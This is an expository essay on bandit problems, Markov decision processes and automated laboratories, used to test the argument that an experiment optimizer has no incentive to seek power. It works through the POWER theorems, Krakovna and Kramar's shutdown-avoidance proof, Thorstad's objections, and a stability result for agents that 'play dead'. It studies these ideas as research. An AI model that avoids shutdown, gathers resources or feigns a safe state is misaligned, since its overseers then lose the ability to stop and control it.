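# Bandit problems, sequential decisions and power-seeking in automated experiments

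## Bandits, Markov decision processes and automated experiments

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among the same few options. Each option gives a random reward, and choosing one does not change the options available next time. Statisticians have studied such problems since 1933, when William R. Thompson asked how a medical trial could shift patients towards the better treatment while the trial was still running. Laboratories now use closely related mathematics to let software pick their next experiment. In the separate literature on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means behaviour that keeps or enlarges an agent's ability to reach its goals, for example by gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. According to one argument about automated laboratories, software that only chooses the next experiment faces a bandit problem and has nothing to gain from seeking power,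 because its choices do not change its later options.

The worry behind that argument is called instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the usual statement of it. A few means are convergent, which means that having them raises an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, and lists five kinds: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. Even an agent whose only goal is to compute more decimals of pi does better if it has more computers and nobody switches it off.

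For Bostrom, self-preservation is useful only to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future, and resources are worth gathering only if the agent can turn them into something it values without giving up too much in the process. Stephen Omohundro had described similar tendencies in 2008 as "basic drives", but Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Bostrom's thesis assumes only a calculation about means and ends, so it could in principle apply even to a simple program that tunes a chemical reaction.

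Whether it applies depends on the program's situation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to a thesis as broad as Bostrom's. A thesis about a wide range of situations also need not hold in every one of them. To study a particular situation, we need a precise way to describe it.

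### Markov decision processes

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of sequential choice. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) bases its formal theory of power-seeking on MDPs.

At each step the agent is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*. It then receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. The state is whatever the past has left behind that affects which actions are available later or what they lead to, so two different histories that end in the same state are interchangeable from then on. A transition function *T*(*s*, *a*) gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum

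*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

and the discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Near 1, a reward a hundred steps away counts for almost as much as one now.

A state is reachable from another if some sequence of actions can lead there. An absorbing state is one that the agent cannot leave, such as permanent shutdown.

A small example has all of these parts. A battery-powered cart collects samples, each worth a reward of 1. It can sprint, which collects 5 samples at once but ruins the battery and leads to an absorbing state where nothing further happens. Or it can recharge, which collects nothing on this step and 1 sample on every step afterwards. Sprinting earns 5, while recharging earns γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Recharging is therefore worth 4 when γ = 0.8, which makes sprinting better,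 but 9 when γ = 0.9, which makes recharging better. The reward counts only samples, so the battery's charge has only instrumental value, meaning that it matters only for what it lets the cart do later.

### The bandit

If no action ever changes the state, the MDP reduces to a single state and a set of actions, called arms, each with its own fixed distribution of payoffs. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals learn, had a two-lever machine built so that they could watch people choose between the levers.

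Write μₐ for the average payoff of arm *a*. If the agent picks arms *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on, its expected return is

μ(*a*₁) + γμ(*a*₂) + γ²μ(*a*₃) + …

Each choice appears in exactly one term of the sum. The agent's choice in round 1 doesn't change what it could earn in round 2, so an agent that knows the averages maximizes the sum by maximizing each term separately, which means taking the best arm every time. The best arm is the same whatever the discount rate, unlike the right decision for the cart, which reversed when γ moved from 0.8 to 0.9.

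What makes bandits hard is that the agent does not know the averages. An arm that has paid badly in five rounds may be a bad arm or an unlucky one, and the only way to find out is to spend more rounds on it. The agent has to divide its rounds between exploring doubtful arms and exploiting the one that looks best. The standard measure of how well it does this is regret, the expected payoff it gives up over *n* rounds by not having played the best arm throughout:

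regret = *n* · max μₐ − E[*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ]

where *X*ₜ is the payoff in round *t*. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than *n*, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. What the agent knows about the arms changes all the time in this process (its current probabilities are its belief state), while the arms themselves stay as they were.

In a common variant, the contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice. For example, a doctor sees a patient's age and test results, and the best treatment may depend on them. But the doctor's choice for one patient doesn't affect which patient comes next.

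### One cycle of a self-driving laboratory

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines a self-driving laboratory as one that selects, carries out and analyses physical experiments by itself within a defined domain. An automated pipetting line qualifies only if its results determine what it does next. King traces most self-driving laboratories to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that used the results of one round of compound screening to choose the next. These laboratories focus on searching a space of possible experiments efficiently, whereas Eve's predecessor, Adam, chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes.

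The software that does the searching is an experiment optimizer, and the commonest kind uses Bayesian optimization. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, set out the problem as follows. The experimenter can choose a set of conditions *x*, such as a temperature, a gas flow and an annealing time. Nature returns a measurement *y* = *f*(*x*) + ε, where *f* is the true response and ε is noise. Nobody knows the formula for *f*, and each look at it costs an experiment. After a few initial experiments to provide data, the loop goes round like this:

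1. Model. The optimizer fits a probabilistic model of *f*, the surrogate, to all results so far. For any untested *x* it gives a predicted mean *m*(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which is small near conditions the laboratory has already measured and large far from them.
2. Score. A second function, the acquisition function, turns the mean and the uncertainty into a score for every candidate experiment. A candidate can score well because the model predicts a good result or because the model is unsure about it.
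3. Run. The equipment carries out the candidate with the highest score.
4. Measure. The instruments return a new value of *y*.
5. Update. The new result joins the data, and the optimizer refits the surrogate.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats *f* as a random curve whose values at nearby conditions tend to be similar. A widely used acquisition function is expected improvement. If *y*_best is the best result so far, the improvement from a new experiment at *x* is max{0, *f*(*x*) − *y*_best}, and the optimizer scores each *x* by the average of this quantity under the surrogate. Any result below *y*_best counts as zero, so a condition whose predicted results vary widely can outscore a safer one. Scoring takes only computing time, as *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) points out, which is why the surrogate is worth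 using.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes about the simplest version of the loop that can be built with commercial equipment. A robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, 250 microlitres in all, and the goal is to match the light absorbance of a target liquid at three wavelengths. For each mixture, the robot takes a new pipette tip, dispenses the four liquids into a well of a plastic plate and stirs them, and a plate reader measures the result. One campaign, meaning one run of the loop from first experiment to last, tests 48 mixtures in about four hours without human intervention. The first 12 mixtures are random. Bayesian optimization chooses the other 36 one at a time, using a variant of expected improvement.

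The optimizer matched the first target on the 21st mixture and the second on the 34th, but it never matched the third. The later wells of that campaign are almost uniformly red, which suggests to Qin and colleagues that the search settled into a narrow region too early. This is a failure of exploration, the ordinary difficulty in a bandit problem. A language model given the same task matched all three targets, each within 23 mixtures.

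### An automated reactor with five recipes

A still simpler laboratory is easier to reason about. Imagine an automated chemical reactor that can follow any of five fixed recipes and has time for 100 runs. The reward for each run is its yield, the percentage of the starting material that ends up as product, and the optimizer aims at the highest total yield over the 100 runs. Unknown to the optimizer, the recipes have these average yields:

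| Recipe | Average yield (%) |
|---|---|
| A | 71 |
| B | 64 |
| C | 58 |
| D | 74 |
| E | 50 |

Results of individual runs vary around the averages. The reactor cleans itself completely between runs, the starting material never runs low, and all 100 runs take place whatever the results. Under these assumptions, the reactor is a five-armed bandit.

The surrogate can be very plain here. Five unrelated recipes have no "nearby" conditions to learn from, so the model holds one mean and one uncertainty for each recipe. Suppose that after some runs the best yield so far is 72. Recipe A has had many runs, and the model predicts 71 with a standard deviation of 1. Recipe D has had a couple of unlucky ones, and the model predicts 68 with a standard deviation of 6. For a normally distributed prediction, expected improvement works out as

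σ[φ(*z*) + *z*Φ(*z*)], with *z* = (*m* − *y*_best)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Recipe A scores about 0.08 and recipe D about 0.91. The optimizer therefore runs D next, although it expects a lower yield from it, and so gets the chance to discover that D is the best of the five.

With 100 runs and five recipes, the optimizer must test some recipes more than once. Repeats are useful because measurements are seldom exact. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that an optimizer may propose a condition it has already tested, and that the repeat helps to estimate the noise or confirm an apparent optimum. But repeating poor recipes lowers the average yield. A crude plan would run every recipe four times and then stay with whichever looks best. Even if it correctly settles on D, the 16 runs of the other recipes lose 4 × (3 + 10 + 16 + 24) =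 212 percentage points in total, and the average yield over the campaign is about 71.9 instead of 74. Bandit algorithms aim to reduce this loss, chiefly by dropping recipes as poor as E sooner.

Chemists have used real reactions in much this way. In *Identifying general reaction conditions by bandit optimization*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) treated sets of reaction conditions as arms and measures of reactivity, such as yield, as the reward. They wanted conditions that work across many different starting molecules, so the variation in an arm's reward came largely from the choice of molecule. In one of their datasets, the arms were four catalytic methods that chemists had tried on 192 molecules each. In simulated campaigns of up to 100 experiments, the best bandit algorithm identified the most general method more often than a simpler plan that tried every arm equally and then committed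 to one. The gain in accuracy was 8% on the four-arm dataset, where the simpler plan was already right more than 80% of the time, and 28% and 31% on two others with 20 or more arms.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that such a system has no incentive to seek power runs as follows.

1. Incentives to seek power need states that differ in what they make reachable. The cart has a reason to spare its battery only because a charged battery leaves it more to do than a dead one. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals (their measure, POWER, puts a number on it for each state), and they prove that in environments with certain symmetries most reward functions make it optimal to keep options available. Shutdown is the standard case. Many models represent it as a state that leads only back to itself, and *Instrumental convergence and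 power-seeking* (2026) observes that it then takes a very particular reward function to make an agent go there.

2. Choosing experiments is a bandit problem, which has no such states. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, report that many self-driving laboratories treat each experiment as a single expensive query, and that a contextual bandit approximates the resulting decision well. They turn to an MDP, or to a version of it in which the agent sees only part of the state, when the experiment is itself a sequence of steps, such as a multi-stage synthesis. The reactor is a case of the single query. Whichever recipe goes into run 40, the same five recipes are on offer for run 41, with the same distributions of yield.

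3. So most objectives give an experiment optimizer no reason to seek power. Replace yield with purity or with low energy use, and a different recipe may come out best. But no choice of recipe puts the optimizer in a better position for the runs that remain.

4. So the system will not seek power. This last step goes from what the objective gives a reason to do to what the software and the machinery will do once somebody has installed them and turned them on.

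## Power as reachable options: what the theorems assume and prove

The first premise of the bandit argument links incentives to seek power to differences in what an agent can reach from each state. It comes from the theorems of Turner and colleagues, who removed the rewards from an MDP to see what the structure of an environment implies by itself. Their "rewardless MDP" keeps the finite sets of states and actions and the transition function *T*(*s*, *a*), and leaves the discount rate γ unspecified. One can then add any reward function and work out what an optimal agent would do.

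### Counting visits

The main example has eight states. From a start state, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or switch itself off by moving to Off, a state that leads only to itself. Each room has an entrance that leads to two inner states, L₁ and L₂ on the left and R₁ and R₂ on the right. The agent can move back and forth between a room's two inner states, but it can never leave the room. On the right it can also stay put in either state. On the left it can stay in L₁ but not in L₂, so an agent that gets the most reward in L₂ can be there only every other step.

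To compare what the agent can do from different states, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution. Write **e**(*s*) for a list with a 1 in the entry for state *s* and 0 everywhere else. If a policy takes the agent through *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, its visit distribution is

**f**(γ) = **e**(*s*₀) + γ**e**(*s*₁) + γ²**e**(*s*₂) + …

or the average of this sum if the transitions are random. It shows how often the agent is in each state, with later visits discounted. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in L₁ makes 10 discounted visits to L₁. One that starts in L₁ and alternates makes about 5.3 visits to L₁ and 4.7 to L₂.

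The return of a policy is then the sum, over all states, of each state's visits multiplied by its reward. The set of all visit distributions available from *s*, written *F*(*s*), therefore contains everything about the environment that an optimal agent at *s* could use. *F*(Off) has one member, *F*(L₁) has two (stay or alternate), and *F*(R₁) has three (stay, alternate, or move to R₂ and stay there). Alternating between R₁ and R₂ is never the unique best choice, because it cannot beat staying in whichever state has the higher reward. The proofs can omit such "dominated" members.

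Visit distributions keep track of an agent's whole path. An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, roughly counts the states an agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that two states can have the same count even though one gives the agent more control over the whole path.

### The POWER formula

To put a number on power, Turner and colleagues let each reward function stand for a goal. If *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the best return attainable from *s* under a reward function *R*, then averaging over a distribution *D* of reward functions gives

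POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and cannot influence that reward. Without the subtraction, a state with a high reward would count as powerful even if the agent could reach no other state from it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average per step.

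Suppose that *D* draws the reward of each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From Off, the agent gets the same reward forever, ½ on average, so its average optimal return is ½ · 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the current ½ leaves ½ · γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives ½. From R₁, the agent can spend every later step in the better of two states, and the larger of two uniform draws averages ⅔. From L₁, it can be in the better of two states on odd-numbered steps, but it is always back in L₁ on even-numbered steps.

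| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER under uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Off | remain off | ½ |
| L₁ | stay, or alternate with L₂ | (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ) |
| R₁ | stay, alternate with R₂, or move to R₂ and stay | ⅔ |

The value for L₁ falls from about ⅔ when γ is near 0 to about 0.58 when γ is near 1. For an agent that considers only the next step, L₁ is as good as R₁.

Two bounds show how POWER depends on the layout. With *n* states and uniform rewards, POWER cannot exceed *n*/(*n* + 1). A state reaches this maximum if the agent can go from it to any state in one step and stay there. If two states lead to each other with certainty in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. So for a patient agent, a large difference in POWER requires a move that it cannot quickly undo.

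An appendix relaxes the assumption that the agent knows how to get to every state it can reach. In its example, an agent has a vast number of actions and five possible end states. Three end states are easy to find, but only two of the actions lead to the other two. An agent that knows nothing acts at random, so its POWER is the average of a single reward draw, which is ½ under uniform rewards. In the same environment, POWER rises to ¾ once the agent can steer to the three easy end states, and to ⅚ once it knows how to reach all five.

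Action *a* seeks more POWER than action *a*′ if the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much POWER as the state *a*′ leads to. By this definition, the battery-powered cart seeks power when it recharges instead of sprinting.

### Permutations and "most"

POWER depends on *D*. If *D* contains only the reward function that rewards being off, Off has the highest POWER. To get a result that holds for any *D*, Turner and colleagues look at what happens when they swap rewards between states.

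A permutation φ of the states reassigns the same rewards among them. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions produced this way. For example, a function that gives reward 1 in L₁ and L₂ and 0 elsewhere makes going left optimal. Swapping each left state with its counterpart on the right gives a function that makes going right optimal. The same swap makes going right optimal for every reward function under which left is strictly better. It doesn't always work in the other direction, because a function that gives reward only in L₂ and R₂ favours the right room, where the agent can stay in the rewarded state, and the swap leaves that function unchanged.

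So we can pair each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right, and some that favour right may remain over. Hence the definition of "most". For two quantities *f*₁ and *f*₂ that depend on the distribution of reward functions,

*f*₁ ≥most *f*₂

means that in every orbit, at least as many members have *f*₁ > *f*₂ as have *f*₁ < *f*₂. Since *D* may consist of a single reward function, the statement covers individual reward functions too.

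This is a weaker claim than "most" ordinarily suggests. Of the eight reward functions that pay 1 in exactly one state, three make right better than left, three make left better, and two favor neither, so the count is a tie. There are 28 reward functions that pay 1 in exactly two states. At γ = 0.9, right is strictly better for 10 of them and left for 8, the two are equally good for 3, and switching off is best for the remaining 7. The count also gives every member of an orbit the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

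### The conditions of the theorems

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, *a* and *a*′, at a state *s*. Let *F*ₐ be the set of visit distributions of policies that take *a* at *s*, and *F*ₐ′ the set for *a*′. The proposition requires that *F*ₐ contain a copy of *F*ₐ′, meaning that some pairwise swap of states, φ, turns every member of *F*ₐ′ into a member of *F*ₐ. Two conclusions follow for every γ from 0 to 1, each with a further condition.

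- If the agent cannot return to *s* after taking *a*′, then E[POWER after *a*] ≥most E[POWER after *a*′].
- If *a* and *a*′ (or actions with identical effects) are the only ways from *s* into the states that lie behind them, then P(*a* is optimal) ≥most P(*a*′ is optimal).

In the example, *a* is going right and *a*′ is going left. The agent cannot come back from the left room, and each room has only one way in. The right room contains a copy of the left one plus an extra option, staying in R₂, which is uniquely optimal for some reward functions. This extra option makes the reverse of each relation fail whenever γ is strictly between 0 and 1. If each set contained a copy of the other, the comparison of which action is optimal would hold in both directions and favour neither.

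Exact copies of whole paths are rare outside small examples. Theorem 6.13 needs only copies of where the agent can end up, but it applies only at γ = 1, where the agent maximizes average reward and nothing that happens on the way matters. What counts there is the long-run pattern of visits, called a recurrent state distribution (RSD). From the start state there are six: remain off, stay in L₁, stay in R₁, stay in R₂, or alternate in one room or the other. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two sets of such patterns. Suppose that *D*₁ contains a copy of *D*₂, and that the patterns in these sets have no states in common with the other non-dominated patterns. Then

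P(*D*₁ is average-optimal) ≥most P(*D*₂ is average-optimal),

where a set counts as average-optimal if at least one of its patterns gives the highest average reward. Again the advantage is strict only if *D*₁ offers some useful pattern beyond the copy. The right room does so compared with the left, and either room does so compared with Off.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state *x* in which the agent could remain for ever. If there is at least one other state in which it could settle, then

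P(some pattern other than "stay in *x*" is average-optimal) ≥most P("stay in *x*" is average-optimal),

and with a third such state the reverse fails. This is the result behind the claim about shutdown. It says only where agents tend to end up, so a robot that tends not to idle for ever in the middle of a room may still cross it. An absorbing state is different, because an agent that enters it has also ended up there. Average-optimal agents therefore tend to stay out of Off altogether. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" state. Most reward functions on the game's states make it average-optimal not to be caught at once, although hardly any of them resemble the usual score.

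Comparing shutdown with survival requires a choice that rules out some later options. If the agent could leave Off as easily as it enters, the corollary would imply only that the agent tends not to stay there.

An action that leads to a state with more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. In another small environment, one action leads to a state with POWER ¾ and a second action to a state with POWER ⅔. Yet under uniform rewards, the first action is optimal with probability only ⅓ and the second with probability ⅔. This can happen because POWER averages how good the outcomes are, while the probability of being optimal depends on how often an action beats the alternatives. Being able to reach a high-POWER state therefore does not by itself give most agents a reason to go there.

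These results all concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Irregular randomness makes exact copies harder to find, which matters for physical equipment. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases, but note that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Goals that training leaves open

An AI system's goal is not drawn at random from an orbit, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals consistent with an agent's training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function, which may differ from the reward function its trainers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions were optimal in all the states it visited in training.

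They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with that training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training doesn't constrain rewards in states that the agent never visited, so a goal that is compatible with training stays compatible if we permute those rewards. The proof that the agent will probably avoid shutdown applies to a new situation where one action shuts it down and none of the states it could go to appeared in training.

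1. Take any compatible goal that makes shutdown optimal. Shutdown earns *r*(off), once.
2. Let *x* be a state that the agent can reach and then revisit indefinitely, and let *V* be the expected discounted number of visits it can make there. Heading for *x* earns at least *r*(*x*) · *V*. Since shutdown is optimal, *r*(off) must be at least that much, and if *V* > 1 then *r*(off) is larger than *r*(*x*).
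3. Swap the two rewards. Heading for *x* now earns at least *r*(off) · *V*, which is more than the *r*(*x*) that shutdown earns, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
4. If there are *n* states like *x*, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* different partners that don't, all of them compatible with training. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With nine such states, that is 90%. The number of states that qualify depends on γ. Suppose the agent can first reach *x* on the third step and then revisit it every ten steps. Then *V* = γ²/(1 − γ¹⁰), which is about 0.72 at γ = 0.8 and 1.24 at γ = 0.9, so the state counts towards *n* at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.8.

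The proof relies on retargetability, a property of decision procedures, instead of assuming optimal behaviour. In Turner and colleagues' environment, an agent that is off collects the reward for being off at every later step. Here it collects that reward only once, which by itself makes shutdown less attractive. The 90% also depends on the assumption, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifications, that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely.

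### Objections to counting goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls permuted goals "motivationally inert". For example, suppose an agent assigns a reward of 3 to Off, 2 to each of the two inner states on the left, 1 to each of the two on the right, and 0 to everything else. This agent switches itself off. It would go right if the rewards of Off and R₂ were exchanged, but it maximizes the values it has and not their permutations, so the exchange gives no information about what it will do.

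A defender can answer that the agent might easily have turned out otherwise, and that if we build many such agents, many will avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that not every permutation could easily have come about. For example, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options also doesn't make a crime more likely, although each addition increases the number of permutations that favour some crime.

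Krakovna and Kramar's count is the natural response, since it drops the goals that training excludes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes their assumption that the remaining goals are equally likely. If they were, a system that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal the first albino snake it met, since albino snakes never appeared in training. Real systems learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases fairly reliably. Thorstad grants that training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, but this would be an empirical point about training, not a consequence of the theorem.

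The chance of getting a goal that favours shutdown depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose that training is *k* times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as it is to produce any one of that goal's *n* partners. If all goals fall into such groups, the chance of getting one that favours shutdown is *k*/(*k* + *n*). With nine partners, it is 10% when *k* = 1 and 90% when *k* = 81. The theorem gives *n* but puts no limit on *k*, which can only be determined from evidence about how training generalizes. I think the disagreement should be about the size of *k*.

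Another objection concerns the word "power". An agent with high POWER is well placed to get what it is after, whatever that may be. Thorstad points out that this is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. To reach the disempowerment of people, one has to add that the agent's goals conflict with theirs and that it would go to extremes for the sake of its options. Taking control away from people might even reduce its options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Turner and colleagues don't claim to have proved this step. They conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone. A laboratory system that keeps its detector calibrated may be seeking POWER in the formal sense, and its operators would be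 glad of it. (A further objection of Thorstad's, the Dreamland example, turns on how one divides the world into states.)

Turner has since given up part of the framework. In 2022 Turner argued that trained systems do not, in general, aim at reward. In the common methods of reinforcement learning, reward adjusts the network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at recognizing rubbish and picking it up, but it won't necessarily try to seize the button that delivers the reward. A year later Turner described the 2021 theorems as correct but practically irrelevant to making AI systems safe, because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. This change of view also shows in the paper's abstract, where Turner and colleagues wrote of agents pursuing "the objectives we specify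 for them" in the 2021 conference version and "their objectives" in a later one.

Given this reservation, we can't infer a trained network's behaviour from the reward that its designer wrote down. A network that did acquire goals of its own, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, might still have the incentives that the theorems describe. The reservation also applies less to an ordinary experiment optimizer. In Bayesian optimization, the acquisition function is written into the program rather than learned through training. But the program maximizes the acquisition score, which need not be the total return that the theorems are about.

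### When the objective is known

In many automated laboratories, then, people can read the objective directly. The theorems still hold for a known reward function, but their conclusion is about its permutations, which nobody intends to run. Solving the problem directly is more informative. For the cart, recharging is better than sprinting exactly when γ is above ⅚, regardless of how many other reward functions would favour recharging.

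Knowing a system's objective doesn't always make an incentive to avoid shutdown less likely. Laboratory objectives such as yield and purity reward the results of experiments, and equipment that is off produces none. The permutations that favour shutdown reward being off instead of the product, and no chemist would choose them. If every run brings some reward, being off brings none, and the system has some action that affects whether it stays on, then staying on is better under all objectives of this kind, not just most of them. Some other ordinary objectives favour shutdown. A system that minimizes its total energy use does best by switching off, although one that minimizes energy per gram of product may have a reason to continue. If each run has a cost, stopping becomes optimal once further runs are expected to gain less than they cost.

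The count of reward functions is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know the objective, such as the designer of a shared facility whose users will each bring their own. Even then, the designer would do better to count the objectives users are likely to bring than all the permutations of one objective.

A known objective also allows a different kind of theorem. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) examine whether an agent that shuts down will still do so after a small change in its environment. They designate certain inescapable states, including shutdown, as safe. Suppose that every policy whose return is within ε of the optimum reaches a safe state in fewer than *N* steps on average. Then in any environment with sufficiently similar rewards and transitions, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum does so in fewer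 than *N* + 1 steps on average, provided it does not "play dead". The guarantee requires a reward function that one can compute. It would suit a laboratory that tests its software on a simulated reactor before connecting the real one.

Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but that the agent can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the guarantee then fails. A reactor in standby, whose software can still start another run, might look to an operator just like one that has shut down.

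## What the theorems say about a bandit, and the smallest change that alters the answer

In the five-recipe reactor, no run affects what later runs can do, so the second premise of the bandit argument is true by construction. We can therefore calculate exactly what an agent stands to gain from each recipe, then change one feature at a time to see when an incentive to keep options open appears. The calculations assume that the agent already knows the average yields.

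### One state or five

Modeled as a bandit, the reactor has a single state *s*, and every recipe leads back to it. All policies therefore share one visit distribution, **e**(*s*)/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so every recipe earns *R*(*s*) on every run and every policy is optimal. POWER(*s*) is the average of *R*(*s*), which is ½ under uniform rewards. This result is correct, but it doesn't help a chemist choose which recipe to run.

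To let the reward depend on the recipe, we can make the recipe part of the state. There are now five states, A to E, and being in state A means that the reactor has just run recipe A. From each state, the agent can move in one step to any of the five, including the one it is in. It will spend every later step in the best of them. If *M* is the highest of the five rewards, then

*V*\*(A, γ) = *R*(A) + γ/(1 − γ) · *M*.

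Subtracting *R*(A) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, as the definition of POWER requires, leaves

POWER(A, γ) = E[*M*] = 5/6,

which is the upper limit *n*/(*n* + 1) for five states and uniform rewards. The other four states have the same POWER, whatever the discount rate. No recipe gains the agent any POWER, and none costs it any.

The result doesn't depend on uniform rewards. Suppose only that each action has the same effect in every state, so that we can write *T*(*a*) instead of *T*(*s*, *a*). The optimal value then satisfies

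*V*\*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + γ · max over *a* of E[*V*\*(*s*′)], with *s*′ drawn from *T*(*a*).

The second term is the same for every *s*, so *V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*) is the same in every state, for every reward function and every discount rate. Its average over any distribution of reward functions is therefore also the same in every state. We don't need permutations or a special sense of "most" to show this. The argument also covers noisy yields, because we could split state A into "A with a good yield" and "A with a poor yield", let chance decide between them, and reach the same conclusion.

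In a contextual bandit, states can differ in POWER. For example, one patient may offer a doctor better prospects than another. But the doctor's choice of treatment doesn't affect who comes next, so no treatment leads to more POWER than another.

### Which conditions of Proposition 6.9 fail

Proposition 6.9, the result about keeping options open, cannot tell us this. Suppose the reactor is in state A, and compare running B with running C. The proposition requires the visit distributions available after B to contain a copy of those available after C. They do, since swapping B and C turns one set into the other. Each of the two conclusions has a further condition, however, and both of these fail:

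- For the conclusion about POWER, the agent must be unable to return to A after running C. It can return on the next run.
- For the conclusion about which action is optimal, running B and running C must be the only ways from A into the states that lie behind them. All five states lie behind them, and the agent can also get there by running D or E.

The visit distributions that begin with a switch to B don't even include a copy of the one for repeating A. Turner and colleagues consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, so an agent that repeats A once repeats it forever. Repeating A therefore gives a single visit distribution, in which the agent never leaves its starting state, whereas the agent does leave that state in every distribution that begins with a switch to B.

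The proposition states sufficient conditions, so its conclusions may still be true when those conditions fail. These failures therefore don't show that the reactor gives no incentive. A reactor with a slow cleaning cycle, described below, also lets the agent return, yet one option there has more POWER than the other. The evidence that the bandit offers nothing to gain comes from the direct calculation.

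### A learning algorithm on five arms

The calculation is about optimal agents, but a real optimizer has to learn. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and includes an example of a bandit with five arms, each of which pays a fixed amount. A learning algorithm has 100 trials and follows an epsilon-greedy rule, playing the arm with the highest estimated payoff with probability 1 − ε and otherwise trying one of the other four at random. Because the payoffs are fixed, one trial of an arm is enough to learn what it pays. After the last trial, the algorithm settles on the arm with the highest estimate.

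It can miss the best arm only by never trying it. In the worst case, the best arm never looks best beforehand, so the algorithm comes across it only while exploring, with probability ε/4 on each trial. The probability that it settles on the best arm after *T* trials is therefore at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)^*T*.

For ε = 0.1 and *T* = 100 this is 0.92. With 300 trials it is above 0.999.

If a list of payoffs makes the algorithm more likely to settle on arm 1 than on all the other arms together, then after we swap the payoffs of arms 1 and 2, it will probably settle on arm 2. The same goes for arms 3, 4 and 5, and the four swaps produce four different lists. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the algorithm is fourfold retargetable from arm 1 to the others. They prove that for such an algorithm, every orbit contains at least four times as many permutations that favour arms 2 to 5 as permutations that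 favour arm 1.

For the reactor, this comes down to simple arithmetic. There are 120 ways to assign the yields 50, 58, 64, 71 and 74 to the five recipes. Recipe A gets the highest yield in 24 of them, and some other recipe gets it in 96. There is nothing special about A, because the same is true of each recipe when we compare it with the other four. (The reactor's yields are noisy, so one trial of a recipe is not enough and the bound doesn't carry over as it stands. But any algorithm that usually finds the best recipe, wherever that is, will follow the payoffs when we exchange them.)

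Many decision rules are retargetable in this sense. A rule that picks an arm at random is, since it picks one of the other four 80% of the time. So are rules that choose the worst arm, or any arm whose reward exceeds some threshold. A fixed protocol that always runs recipe A is not. Chemists want an experiment optimizer to find a different recipe when the objective changes, which is close to wanting it to be retargetable over recipes.

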